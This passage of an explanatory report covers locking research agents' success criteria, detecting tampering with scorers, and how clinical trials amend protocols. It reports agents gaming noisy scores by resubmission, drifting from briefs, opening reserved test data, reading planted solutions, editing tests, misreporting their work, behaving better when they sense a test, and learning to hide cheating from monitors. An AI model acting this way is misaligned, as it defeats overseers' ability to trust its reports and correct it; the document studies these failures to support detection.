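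A stricter threshold reduces false successes but also rejects more real ones. The last column of the table shows how often a change passes if it truly improves the score by two standard deviations.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | One useless change passes | At least one of 100 useless changes passes | A real gain passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 99.9% | 69% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 90% | 50% |
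| 2.5 | 0.6% | 46% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 13% | 16% |
| 3.3 | 0.05% | 5% | 10% |

It is usually better to keep a moderate threshold and test the winner again on data not used in the search. A useless change that won by luck has only a 2.3% chance of passing again, so the overall chance of a false success falls from 90% to about 2%. The final check can also be more precise, because it covers only one candidate. Averaging four fresh measurements halves the noise, so a change whose real gain is twice the original standard deviation passes about 98% of the time.

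Before the search starts, the researcher must lock the rules for choosing the winner and for running the final check. If the agent can submit its ten best changes to the final check and report any that pass, the chance of a false success rises again to about 21%. Repeating a failed check until it passes also raises that chance. The researcher must also lock the noise estimate, because an agent that underestimates the noise makes "two standard deviations" easier to reach.

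These figures assume independent experiments. In a real search, each experiment builds on earlier ones, so the exact chances will differ.

### Agents that resubmit the same work

Some agents deliberately exploit this kind of luck. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes contests in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred pieces of work. A hidden test scored each submission, and a leaderboard showed the scores.

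In one contest, an agent decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row. When the researchers asked what it was doing, it said that "the finalist takes my maximum" and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

In another case, language models graded a blog post. The same text scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, so the agents kept resubmitting it, hoping for a high score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to try something new, but they made slightly larger edits to the wording and then went back to resubmitting. The brief had told the agents to maximise the score, and they gave that priority over the later instruction.

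The selection rule already rewarded the luckiest of an unlimited number of attempts, so these agents did not need to edit the scorer or the criteria. Explaining the true goal may not stop an agent from chasing lucky scores. In a comment on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a reader describes giving Claude Fable 20 submissions for an image-processing task. The brief explained that only a separate hidden test counted and that the visible scores were a rough guide. The last 13 submissions were still variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. A final check on fresh data would prevent that luck from affecting the verdict, but the agent had already wasted most of its attempts.

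### The Philadelphia Fed study

Shin's forecasting study, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper from August 2026, combined a fixed evaluator with a final check. It started from an earlier method for combining 23 professional forecasts of euro area growth. The method selects some of the forecasters and moves their weights closer to equal, and the user has to choose two settings. With the best settings, chosen in hindsight, its error was 7% lower than that of a simple average. Shin asked the agent to find a rule for choosing the settings without hindsight.

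The evaluator gave the agent's script only past data and computed its error over 65 quarters. The agent kept 42, 61 and 46 changes in the three searches. The table compares the final methods with an averaging rule from the earlier study, both on the search data and on the data Shin added afterwards. Errors are relative to the simple average, and lower is better.

| Method | Search data (to 2016) | New data (2017 to 2025) | New data without 2020 |
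|---|---|---|---|
| Best average of up to six forecasters (earlier study) | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 3 looked better than Run 1 during the search. Without the final check, Shin would have had no way to know that Run 3's gain would not last.

Even for Run 2, a difference this large on the new data would occur about 13% of the time if the method were no better than the average. When Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from current sources, the figures for Runs 1 and 2 hardly changed, but Run 3's fell from 1.089 to 0.962.

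Whether Run 2 succeeded depends on the goal. It produced the best forecasts, but it had drifted to a different method and no longer answered Shin's question. Three earlier versions from Runs 1 and 3 stayed closer to the task and scored between 1.005 and 1.027 on the new data, slightly worse than the simple average. If the agent could have changed the goal to "find a good forecasting method", its report would have shown a clear success, and readers would not have learned that the search had probably failed to find what Shin wanted. With the original goal fixed, Shin can report both the probable failure and the unexpected discovery.

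The agent departed from the brief without editing it. Shin distinguishes restrictions that a program can check, such as which file the agent may change, from restrictions that depend on meaning, such as "do not combine with other methods". A write lock would have prevented the agent from changing that second instruction but could not have made the agent follow it.

The stopping rule was also not strictly enforced. The brief set a limit of about 200 experiments per search, but the controlling script checked the count only before starting a new session. A session under way could exceed the limit, and one search reached 232 experiments.

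### Which parts of a brief to lock

The written instructions to lock are those that determine what counts as success and what the agent may do to achieve it. Locking every instruction would make the agent less useful, because it needs to revise its plans during a long task.

| Part of the brief | Example | May the agent edit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find a training recipe that learns best in five minutes | No |
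| Limits | Change only `train.py`; install no new packages | No |
| Success criteria | Beat the baseline by two standard deviations in one final check; stop after 100 experiments | No |
| Plan | Try different learning rates first, then model sizes | Yes |
| Task breakdown | Split the work on the optimizer into three steps | Yes |

The simplest way is to keep the goal, limits and criteria in a locked file and the plan in a second file that the agent can edit. If everything is in one file, locking it stops the agent from updating its plan, and leaving it unlocked lets the agent rewrite the goal.

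Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a similar separation. An agent on a long project works in sessions, each starting with no memory of the earlier ones. The agent has to rely on written records, so a mistaken summary of the task could mislead every later session.

In Anthropic's system, a first agent turns the user's request into a list of features that the finished software must have. The list has more than 200 entries, according to Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post. In each later session, a coding agent reads the progress notes, builds one feature, tests it in a browser and updates the list, where it may change only the "passes" field. According to a guide by JR Academy, the rules also forbid removing or editing test items.

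Each entry in the list describes something the software must do, so the list acts as the success criteria even though it may look like a task breakdown. The agent can still choose which feature to build next and how to build it. If it could delete entries, it could finish the project by removing whatever it had failed to build.

Anthropic stores the list as JSON, a structured data format, because it found the model less likely to make inappropriate changes to JSON files than to Markdown files. The choice of format would hardly matter if the agent were unable to change the rest of the file, so the restriction to the "passes" field appears to be an instruction rather than an enforced lock. A program could enforce it by comparing the list before and after each session and rejecting any other change.

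The coding agent also decides whether a feature passes. A fixed list stops it from removing a requirement, but it can still mark an unfinished feature as done. In a later post, Anthropic describes a system with a separate evaluator alongside the agents that plan and write the software. Such a system could allow only the evaluator to change "passes".

Designers can also turn some of the limits into automatic checks. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that searched for ways to reduce failures such as deception in other models. The tests, metric and target model were fixed. An agent could easily make a model less deceptive by making it less capable, so the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores on three standard tests of general ability. When they then tried the best methods on a held-out test, the improvements carried over, even to models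 up to 4.7 times as large.

### Written rules that did not stop the run

In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, the systems researcher Christopher Meiklejohn describes what can happen without such checks. He wanted a tool to recognise songs at live concerts by the band Goose. He gave an autonomous program the objective, the recordings and the rules, and let it choose, run and interpret its own experiments.

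Meiklejohn told the program to keep its training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. But the program had split pairs of recordings, not individual recordings. It could compare performance A with B during training and A with C during testing, so the test included performances it had trained on. When he corrected the split, the reported accuracy fell.

He stopped the project and started again with a written method that reserved 25 recordings of five songs for a final test. The method also ruled out an earlier shortcut, which treated the first and last 90 seconds of a track as composed music and everything between them as improvisation. The program's first code used the shortcut again. While it was still choosing its method, the program opened 22 of the 25 reserved recordings. A label in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing prevented the program from opening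 them.

Meiklejohn discarded the results of both attempts. In *The Machine in the Lab*, he recalls that they came with clean code, persuasive charts and conclusions that sounded finished.

The program does not seem to have edited the written method, so a write lock on that document would have made no difference. Meiklejohn recommends building the rules into the process, so that the program rejects any pair that shares a performance between training and testing, and the reserved recordings stay inaccessible until someone records their release. He also wants a run to stop when its code contradicts its written method.

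The last of these checks is much harder to build because it requires comparing code with ordinary prose. A partial solution would be to store important choices, such as where each song's composed section ends, in a locked file that the analysis code has to use. The evidence here is one person's experience, without a better-protected project to compare it with, but it shows how a run can break its rules while its reports look sound.

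### When people learn what they want from the results

Locking the criteria assumes that someone knows in advance what a good result looks like, and often nobody does. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced programmers create automatic checks for a language model that listed the names mentioned in tweets. The participants chose criteria, graded examples as good or bad, and used a tool that looked for checks matching their grades.

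Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw kinds of errors they had not expected, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some outputs before they could work out what their criteria were.

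Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because the participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A criterion locked on the first day could therefore reward the wrong thing for the rest of the project.

One of Arcadia Impact's contests supports this objection. The agents had to plant in a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, which made the official metric useless. They then invented harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. The researchers considered this by far their most successful run, and a second run with the same task went similarly.

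But changing the criteria doesn't always improve them. When the two participants relaxed the proper noun rule from "all" to "most", they may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard because the model kept failing to meet it. The edit would look the same either way. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among experts and ordinary users, and raises the question of how far such changes are genuine and how far people are reacting to the particular outputs they happened to see.

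People's standards can also vary without any deliberate change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate AI-generated research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher also rated one human-written idea both times, without being told it would appear again. The two ratings of this idea agreed only moderately (0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10. The rise could have been chance, as its confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01.

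Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their AI system to match the first ratings and used it to select the ideas for the second round. Its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in the rating of the repeated idea. Almost half of the ideas were the same in both rounds, which also left less room for improvement. The study supports both sides of the argument, because locking one person's ratings as the standard may lock in a passing mood, but letting the standard move can lead a team to mistake a more generous grader for a better system. Including an unchanged item in every round is an easy way to detect the second problem.

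### Explore first, then test with fixed rules

Criteria drift is a good reason to look at outputs before locking the criteria. One of Shankar's participants, who had chosen criteria first, suggested that everyone should have to look at 20 examples before starting. But criteria drift doesn't justify judging a result by criteria that someone chose after seeing that result.

Scientists deal with this by separating exploratory work from confirmatory work. In exploratory work, researchers look for ideas, so they can change the metric, the threshold or even the question as they go. In confirmatory work, they test one of those ideas on fresh data under rules they have already fixed. An agent can follow the same sequence: it explores freely, a person approves the goal and criteria that emerge, and the harness locks them before the confirmatory test. If that test suggests a better criterion, the new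 criterion applies to the next test and can't be used to rescore the last one.

Vaccaro argues for this separation in experiments on AI agents, where human researchers make choices such as which model to test and how to word the prompt. The argument does not cover agents that change their own evaluation, but the statistical problem is the same.

Vaccaro showed how much such choices matter by testing whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have published almost any conclusion by choosing a combination after seeing the results.

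The economist John Horton and colleagues could see little benefit in preregistering such experiments "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily keep trying until something works and leave the failures out of the paper. The same argument applies at least as strongly to an agent that can run 100 experiments while its user sleeps.

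Vaccaro's enforcement method is less suitable for agents. The proposed template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that they have not started collecting data, and it relies partly on their fear of harming their reputation if they lie. A designer can't count on an agent having a similar fear, so the harness should record every attempt automatically and prevent the agent from editing the rules.

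Preregistration also allows planned changes. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit to making a task easier if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and to using harder questions if it is above 90%. Arcadia Impact could have used a similar rule for the contest in which the agents reached the maximum score immediately. The brief could have included a switch to a harder hidden test if the first few submissions scored above 90%. Unplanned changes need a separate amendment procedure.

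Some criteria can keep changing during the work if they guide the agent without deciding the verdict. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly improves the software around an agent and revises its list of the agent's weaknesses in every round. The judge that looks for those weaknesses isn't told whether the agent succeeded at the task. The overall objective stays fixed, and the system accepts an update only if the score on a separate set of tasks improves by more than a fixed margin. The researchers reserve a third set of tasks for the final results.

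On this third set, the system averaged 53.7% with one underlying model and 38.0% with another, compared with 49.2% and 32.7% for the best competing methods. It did well even though the final criteria never changed. Most of the tasks, such as mathematics problems and software repairs, had clear measures of success from the start, so the results are weaker evidence about projects where people are still working out what they want. The harder tests that Arcadia Impact's agents invented had a similar role, guiding the work without replacing the official score.

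The need for fresh data limits how often a team can explore and then confirm. Once the team uses the results of a final test to choose the next experiment, that test has become part of the exploration. Meiklejohn faced this problem when the project returned to recognising songs. Each new Goose concert provided recordings that were new to the program, but could serve as a fresh test only once.

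## How is tampering detected, and how reliably?

An agent may find a way around a lock, and designers leave some parts open because the agent needs them, so someone must also look for tampering. The score alone is not enough to detect it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose the verifier accepts only correct answers in one training run but accepts some wrong ones in another. If it gives the same feedback in both, the training records look the same. A monitor that sees only these records will raise the alarm equally often in both runs, so an alarm is no evidence that the verifier accepted wrong answers.

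Useful detection methods use something in addition to the score, such as a copy of the original files, a second scorer, a log of what the agent opened, or tests the agent has not seen.

### File fingerprints and second scores

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common example, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The designer records the hash of `prepare.py` before the run, and the evaluator computes it again before scoring. If the two differ, the file has changed.

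The agent must not be able to edit the recorded hash. Otherwise it could change `prepare.py` and replace the recorded hash with the new one, and the check would pass. The program that compares the hashes needs the same protection. Trial registries protect old versions of their records for the same reason.

A hash comparison detects any change to the files it covers, but not whether the change matters, so an added comment triggers the same alarm as a rewritten metric. It misses changes to a library that was left off the list of files to check, edits the agent reverses before the check, and changes in memory like those o3 made in METR's tests. It also doesn't show whether an agent has read the answers.

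Evaluators can cover some of these gaps by scoring the finished work again with a clean scorer and comparing the result with the agent's reported score. This exposes a false score even if the agent changed the original scorer only in memory, provided the agent's code can't interfere with the clean scorer. It fails when the agent has copied the answers or trained on the test data, because both scorers then give the same inflated result.

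### Reviewing edits and logging file access

Unlike a hash, Git can show a reviewer which lines each edit changed, so the reviewer can judge whether a change matters. But a tired reviewer could easily miss a one-line change among a hundred edits, such as removing the division by ln 2 from autoresearch's scorer. Git also doesn't record changes outside the project, such as an altered library. If the agent can rewrite the Git history, the evaluator needs to copy each version elsewhere during the run.

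An access log records which files a program opens, so it can reveal reading as well as editing. It is easiest to interpret when the agent has no legitimate reason to open a file. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) created such cases on purpose by planting shortcuts in 21 text-based games and automatically recording whenever an agent used one. In the word-guessing game Wordle, a hidden file contained the answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, a bug let the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one.

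Each of 12 models played the games in series of three. On average, they used a planted shortcut in 17% of the series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The method needs no human or AI judge, but it assumes that the original game has no other flaws. It also doesn't show why an agent took a shortcut. An agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. However, Roth and colleagues found that a model that had used a shortcut once almost always did so again.

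Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (August 2026) applied the method to 89 programming and command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They added a folder called `admin` containing the reference solution and the tests, and logged every access to it. With no extra instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. The rate fell to 15.9% with a general warning against unintended shortcuts, and to zero when the prompt told the model not to access solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when the prompt explicitly told it not to read `admin`.

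These rates are minimum estimates, because the log covers only the planted files. The logging program also appears to run inside the agent's environment, so an agent with enough permissions might be able to switch it off.

Not every access is clearly cheating. Roth and colleagues describe the folder's README as a sign that agents should not explore the folder, but its text only explains what the files are for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the grading file, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without it. The log records that run the same way as one where the agent copies the solution and hides having done so.

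The log could also trigger an alarm during a run. In 160 runs with the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, so an immediate alarm could often stop the agent early.

### EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three detection methods on the same work. Its benchmark, first released in November 2025, contains 154 difficult programming problems, each in a folder with a problem statement, a solution file, a test script and a file of test cases. The agent has ten minutes and can edit everything in the folder. The tests are sound on 145 problems, but on the other 9 they contradict the problem statement or reject some valid answers.

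The main comparison covered 462 submissions from OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all running models from 2025. The researchers reviewed the submissions that at least one method had flagged. Their tables show 14 cases of reward hacking, 9 of them on the 9 faulty problems.

Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, as **hidden tests**. They treated a submission as suspicious if it passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Human review of the 14 suspicious submissions found 7 cases of reward hacking. Another 3 were crude shortcuts, such as always returning 0 for large inputs. The remaining 4 were honest attempts with a slow algorithm or a missed edge case, and each failed only one hidden test.

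The hidden tests missed half of the reward hacking. In three of the missed cases, the agent had hard-coded some of the answers but still failed the visible tests, so it gained nothing. On the sound problems, only one case of reward hacking passed all the tests, and that solution was correct anyway. Hidden tests seem better at preventing undeserved passes than at finding every attempt to cheat.

**Edit detection** flagged any change to the test files. It flagged only Gemini, which deleted the test script in five or six cases, apparently to tidy up after passing. In another case, Gemini removed the script's time limit, which the researchers counted as reward hacking even though the solution passed the original tests. Edit detection missed the other 13 cases, where the agents had written the answers into their solutions or read them from the test file.

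The **language model judge** read the problem statement and the agent's final code. Gabor and colleagues checked several judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude. On the sound problems, GPT-5 missed no known cases and raised one false alarm. On the faulty problems, it missed two and raised two false alarms, most of them debatable. The hidden tests added so little to the judge's results that the researchers dropped them when comparing more models.

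This is encouraging, but there were only about a dozen cases to find. The researchers only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged, so a trick that fooled every method would probably have counted as honest work. Short contest programs are also easier to judge than large software projects. Gabor and colleagues note that an earlier study found judges much less reliable on SWE-bench's real software repairs than on contest problems.

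### Judging by contrast

Judges did worse on the longer, subtler examples in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Its dataset, TRACE, contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging about 26 messages each. An AI model wrote the conversations, and software engineers checked them. Slightly more than half contain reward hacking.

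GPT-5.2 scored a macro F1 of 45% when it judged one conversation at a time and 63%, the best result of any model, when it saw ten together and could compare them. Macro F1 combines how many cases the judge finds with how often it is right, averaged over hacked and clean conversations, so 63% is not the share of hacks it caught.

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 points from comparing several conversations at once, more than any other model. When it judged one conversation at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Seeing several attempts gives a judge a better idea of what ordinary work looks like, and comparison helped more when most of the conversations in the group contained no hacks. In autoresearch, an evaluator could show the judge ten edits at once, but if the agent cheated in most of them, cheating would look normal.

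Judges were fairly good at recognising mechanical cheating, such as changes to a test, but poor when they had to understand what the user wanted. They also gave too much weight to what the user and the agent said. If the user accepted a bad solution, judges often cited this as proof that nothing was wrong. They were similarly lenient when the agent described a flaw in its work.

The models are from January 2026 or earlier, so current judges may do better. The researchers also asked for subtle hacks when they generated the conversations, which probably made the test harder than ordinary monitoring.

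### Why most flags can be false alarms

When tampering is rare, most of the edits that a fairly accurate detector flags can still be clean. Suppose a detector catches 85% of tampering and wrongly flags 9% of clean edits. If an agent makes 1,000 edits and 20 are tampering, the detector would flag 17 of those 20 and about 88 clean edits, so about 84% of its flags would be wrong.

- The detector catches 17 of the 20 and misses 3.
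- It also flags about 88 of the 980 clean edits.

Of the 105 flags, only 17 are right, or about one in six. In general, the share of correct flags is:

(catch rate × tampering rate) ÷ (catch rate × tampering rate + false-alarm rate × clean rate)

Here that is (0.85 × 0.02) ÷ (0.85 × 0.02 + 0.09 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

METR's experience with GPT-5 suggests these figures are realistic. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%). Its detector missed 16.7% of those cases and wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean runs. That would mean 15 correct flags and about 35 false alarms, so about three in ten flags would be right.

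The result depends heavily on how common tampering is, which is often unknown. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, cites earlier audits of cybersecurity tests that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Dreadnode's own audit of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when the prompt did not warn against it. Faisal reported that the rates in Gray Swan's tracker range from 0.8% to 62.8% depending on the model. The table uses these rates to show how much the value of a flag can vary, although the sources count several kinds of cheating in whole runs.

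| Share of edits that are tampering | Correct flags per 1,000 edits | False alarms per 1,000 edits | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 | 90 | 3% |
| 0.8% | 7 | 89 | 7% |
| 2% | 17 | 88 | 16% |
| 3.4% | 29 | 87 | 25% |
| 37.1% | 315 | 57 | 85% |
| 62.8% | 534 | 33 | 94% |

At a rate of 2%, a flag justifies having a person review an edit, but not rejecting it automatically. One night of autoresearch with 100 edits would produce 10 or 11 flags, which is a manageable number to review. A company checking 10,000 edits would get more than 1,000, and reviewers who keep finding false alarms may stop reading carefully.

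A second detector can reduce the number of false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 14 of the 17 correct flags and only 8 of the 88 false alarms. About two thirds of the remaining flags would be right, but requiring both detectors to agree would catch only 72% of the tampering. Another language model is unlikely to be that independent, since Deshpande and colleagues found that their three best judges agreed about 91% of the time. A different kind of check, such as scoring the work again with a clean scorer, would be better.

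Reviewers should also check some edits that the detector did not flag, and reading every edit that produced a new best score makes more sense than picking at random. Only 3 of the 895 unflagged edits are tampering, so someone who reads 50 at random has about a 15% chance of finding one. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments but found only 20 improvements, which a person can read in an afternoon. Tampering should also be more common among edits that raised the score, so a flag on one of them deserves more trust.

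### Honest faults and tampering

A mismatch between the agent's reported score and the evaluator's doesn't, on its own, show whether the agent tampered with the scorer. Suppose an agent reports a `val_bpb` of 0.95, but the evaluator retrains the model with a clean copy of the harness and gets 0.97. Tampering could explain the gap, but training involves random steps, so two honest runs can also differ. The evaluator's machine may also be slower and complete less training in five minutes, the agent may have copied the wrong line from its log, or the clean scorer could contain a bug.

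The evaluator can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time:

1. Score the same trained model with both the agent's version of the scorer and the clean one. If the results differ by more than the scorer's normal variation, inspect the differences between the two versions. An edit by the agent that produced the false score is tampering, even if the agent made it by mistake.
2. If the two scorers agree, train the model several times with different random seeds to see how much the score normally varies.
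3. If the reported score is still outside that range, compare the machines, the library versions and the original log.

Some of EvilGenie's problems have faulty tests that an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding the expected answers. Gabor and colleagues accept that correcting the test file might be reasonable or even desirable. But an agent that corrects a test changes how its own work is judged, so a person should confirm the fault and rescore the work. A high rate of tampering on one task is a good reason to examine the task before blaming the agent.

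Reviewers can also mistake tampering for a fault in the detector. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on a new benchmark. The graders flagged some of its solutions, but its explanations sounded so honest that peralice first suspected a bug in the graders. The code showed that the graders were right. Fable's solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones it had claimed to use, and the difference mattered. Reviewers should therefore check the files before reading the agent's account.

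### When a clean test is misleading

Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the benchmark's scenarios. On average it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. To find out whether Fable 5.2 behaved better because it recognised a test, peralice took one scenario where it did cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

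| Model | Took a shortcut, original prompt | Took a shortcut, told it was a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a model cheats less when it believes it is being tested, a low cheating rate in tests may not carry over to ordinary work. For comparison, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task whose scoring had a known weakness that nobody had planted as a trap. The model exploited the weakness by doing much of its work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured.

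However, peralice calls the results "all very tentative". peralice spent only a couple of days on the research and tested the added line in a single scenario. This was the only prompt change peralice repeated from an earlier experiment, because it had seemed the most revealing. The line is also more obvious than anything a model would normally see. The post's first title described Fable 5.2 as "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice withdrew that title after a reader's comment.

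Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested can affect a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked this awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Google DeepMind's paper *AutoHoney* placed opportunities for covert misbehaviour in four real software projects and gave models goals that conflicted with their task. Models that recognised the test usually misbehaved less, but some took the opportunity anyway.

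Evaluators can run each scenario with and without a line like peralice's. A large difference suggests that the low rate depends on the model knowing it is in a test. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test without being told. Evaluators should therefore also apply their detectors to ordinary work. However, the AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

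### Why training against a detector can teach concealment

If a developer penalises the model during training whenever a detector flags tampering, the model can earn a higher reward either by not tampering or by tampering in ways the detector misses.

Suppose a model can cheat by editing the test file, which the detector flags 95% of the time, or by disguising the answers inside its solution, which the detector flags 20% of the time. If flagged attempts are penalized, training will tend to replace the first method with the second, unless honest work earns more reward than either. The number of flags then falls, and the developer may conclude that the model has become more honest. The detector's original catch rate of, say, 85% also no longer applies, because it was measured on different ways of cheating.

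In a March 2025 paper that Gabor and colleagues cite, OpenAI researchers warned of this effect. They penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan, so the monitor had less to detect.

Instructions can also change how a model cheats. When Kouremetis gave models stricter warnings, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure. A monitor that detected only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

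Developers can keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the results. If the detector used in training raises fewer flags but the reserved one does not, the model has probably learned to evade the first detector. The reserved detector is no longer a reliable check if developers repeatedly adjust the training until its flags disappear too.

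## How do clinical trials change their rules without spoiling the result?

A change to fixed rules can also be a correction. In the blood pressure trial, recruitment might be so slow that the investigators need to raise the upper age limit. A report from another country might show that the drug harms people with kidney disease, who should then no longer join. Or new laboratory work might suggest that the drug takes six months to act, so measuring its main effect at twelve weeks would be too early. Keeping the original rules would endanger participants in the kidney disease case and waste their effort in the other two.

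Most drug trials change their rules at some point. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development examined 952 protocols in 2022. About three quarters had at least one substantial amendment, up from 57% in 2015, according to CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows*. The share was 89% in phase 2 trials, which look for early signs that a drug works, and 82.4% in the larger phase 3 trials meant to confirm it. The center counted only changes that needed outside approval and the participants' renewed consent. *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (Getz, 2023) reports that the average number of amendments per protocol has also risen in every phase.

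An earlier Tufts analysis, also reported by CenterWatch, found that substantial amendments most often changed who could take part in a trial or which safety checks participants received. Companies considered nearly half of these amendments avoidable. The median cost of one in phase 3 was $535,000, so companies have good reason not to amend a protocol casually. An amendment alone is therefore weak evidence of misconduct. To judge one, a reader needs to know who proposed it, whether they had seen results by treatment group, who approved it, and whether the report gives its date and reason.

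### Who has to approve a change

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings together regulators and drug companies to write common guidelines for trials. Under its guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), those running a trial should periodically review new scientific knowledge in case the trial needs modifying. But nobody may make a change until an ethics committee has approved a written amendment, with two exceptions. Investigators can act at once to remove an immediate hazard to participants, but must then report what they did. Local rules may also let them make purely logistical changes without waiting for approval.

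The guideline recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one from outside the institution. Investigators and sponsors can answer the committee's questions, but only members independent of both may vote.

US and EU law also involves a regulator in major changes. Under US rules for trials of experimental drugs, a sponsor has to submit to the FDA, the US drug regulator, any change to a phase 2 or 3 protocol that significantly affects the participants' safety, the scope of the investigation or its scientific quality. The change can begin once the FDA has received it and an ethics committee has approved it. The EU's clinical trials regulation requires prior authorisation for a "substantial modification", meaning a change likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights or on the reliability of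 the data. Both systems let a sponsor deal with an urgent danger first and notify the authorities afterwards, within seven days in the EU.

These approvals protect the participants better than they protect the result. An ethics committee's job is to protect the people in the trial, so it may see no harm in moving the main blood pressure reading from week 12 to week 24. But if the sponsor already knows that the drug did better at week 24, the change biases the result even if the committee approves it.

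### Why it matters who has seen the results

E9, ICH's guideline on statistics, which the FDA issues as guidance in the United States, advises investigators to make any changes to the rules on who may join a trial "without breaking the blind" and always to record them in an amendment. Investigators may recalculate the number of participants if blinded data show that their assumptions were wrong, but they should explain how they preserved the blinding.

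E9 also allows a last round of corrections to the analysis plan after the final participant's last visit. Statisticians check the data without knowing who received which treatment, update the plan if necessary, and sign it before anyone reveals the groups. The sponsor records when the plan was signed and when the groups were revealed. Only analyses planned in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

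*Changes to aspects of ongoing randomised controlled trials with fixed designs*, a 2020 paper by a group at the University of Sydney, distinguishes two ways a trial's analysis can change. A reactive revision changes a written rule in response to new information, such as the result of another trial. A discretionary decision settles something the protocol left open, such as whether to exclude a few patients who turned out to be ineligible. Either can bias the result, and the risk depends on whether the person choosing knows how the treatment groups are doing.

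The researchers started from a real trial of pravastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 9,014 patients with heart disease. From its data they built 100,000 artificial trials in which the drug did nothing and 100,000 in which it cut the rate of death from heart disease by 15%. They analysed each trial in up to 72 statistically defensible ways, by combining three outcomes, three rules on which patients to count and eight sets of adjustments for patients' characteristics.

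In one version, the investigators chose the analysis without seeing the results. They had a 50% chance of switching from the original plan to another analysis picked at random. Useless drugs still passed the test 5.0% of the time, as intended. In the other version, the investigators saw the results of all 72 analyses and reported the one with the smallest p-value, and useless drugs passed 23% of the time. If the analyses had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − 0.95^72, or about 97%. It was much lower because the analyses used mostly the same patients and deaths.

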